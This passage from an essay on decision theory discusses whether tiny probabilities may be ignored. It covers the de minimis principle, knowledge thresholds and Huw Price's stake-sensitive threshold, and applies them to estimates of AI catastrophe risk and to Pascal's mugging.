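Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, argue that no threshold rule is acceptable. If they are right, a person can't treat a real credence as zero and has to defend one of the other two claims. Their follow-up note, Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022), *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?*, describes the argument as a dilemma between applying the principle locally, to one risk at a time, and globally, to all risks together.

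In Kosonen's example, the local version of the principle would let people who fire guns into the air ignore the risk to each potential victim in turn. Applying the principle globally would avoid this problem, but ordinary people don't have the time or information to add up every risk a decision involves.

The global version of the rule is easier to apply to AI catastrophe than this suggests, because forecasters have already estimated the total probability and nobody needs to add up the risk from each AI system. But most of these estimates are well above the thresholds, so this version doesn't help people dismiss the risk.

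Lundgren applies the argument to AI in a short post, *AI Risks and Do We Have to Care About the Implausible?* Some writers on AI safety describe elaborate disaster scenarios, and their critics reply that these are too implausible to deserve attention. Lundgren answers that implausibility alone is no reason to ignore a risk. He thinks people must evaluate a scenario first, but they may then conclude that it calls for no serious action, that it does, or that it was less implausible than the critics thought.

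The risk researchers Terje Aven and Seif defended the principle as useful for handling risk in practice, and Stefánsson and Lundgren responded by clarifying their dilemma. The question in their title is whether a knowledge threshold could save the principle. One natural version would let a person ignore a risk only if its probability is low *and* they have strong evidence that it is low. Poor evidence would then be a reason to keep counting the risk. This would fix the worst feature of epistemic rounding down, which lets people round a probability to zero because their evidence is poor.

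Someone who guesses that AI has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe would fail this test, since nobody has knowledge that good about AI. But the knowledge threshold doesn't escape the dilemma. The people firing guns might know precisely how small the risk to each person is, so the local version would still let them ignore a bullet that will very probably hit someone.

### Big bang, low bar

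The philosopher Huw Price proposes that the more damage something could do, the more improbable it has to be before people may ignore it. This principle, which gives *Big Bang, Low Bar* its title, differs from probability thresholds like Buffon's, which stay the same whether an outcome would kill one person or everyone.

Price compares this with how institutions treat mistakes. Emergency rooms accept many false alarms about heart attacks because missing a real one is much worse, while criminal courts let some guilty people go free to avoid convicting the innocent. If wrongly dismissing an AI catastrophe would be far worse than wrongly investigating one, the people who want to dismiss it carry the heavier burden of proof. Price thinks some commentators have not met that burden, including the editors of *Nature*, who in 2023 called for an end to talk of AI doomsday.

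He takes a rough number from commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident per ten million flights. He suggests that an acceptable risk from AI to the whole species should be no higher than this. For eight billion people, a one-in-ten-million risk amounts to 800 expected deaths. The person with 10% credence in growth has an averaged probability of 0.001, which is 10,000 times that limit.

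That is a threshold for taking a risk seriously, which can require little effort. The same person had good reason to reject a ten-year halt. Under Price's principle, they can still reject it, but they must keep checking whether the halt's downsides or the probability of catastrophe have changed.

A threshold that keeps falling as the stakes rise can leave a person vulnerable to Pascal's mugger. Suppose the threshold is inversely proportional to the number of lives at stake, so that a risk counts whenever it amounts to at least 800 expected deaths. If a person gives the mugger's threat a credence of one in a billion, the mugger only has to threaten 800 billion lives. If the threshold fell more slowly, he would have to name a larger number, but some number would be large enough as long as the threshold approached zero. The person can escape if their credence falls faster than the threshold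 as the threat grows, or if the threshold stops falling at some point. But a threshold that stops falling is a fixed threshold for the largest harms, with the same problems as other fixed thresholds.

Price accepts that the objection is reasonable, and says that any practical answer has to rely on the expertise of the people who raise the alarm. The mugger has none, whereas some leading AI scientists are worried about AI. He also thinks the objection is irrelevant to AI, because people's estimates of the probability of disaster are far from tiny. That answer is enough for anyone who accepts the published estimates even approximately. It won't persuade someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is as improbable as the mugger's threat, but that person is claiming a near-zero credence, and Price would ask whether they have realistically estimated the probability that they are wrong.
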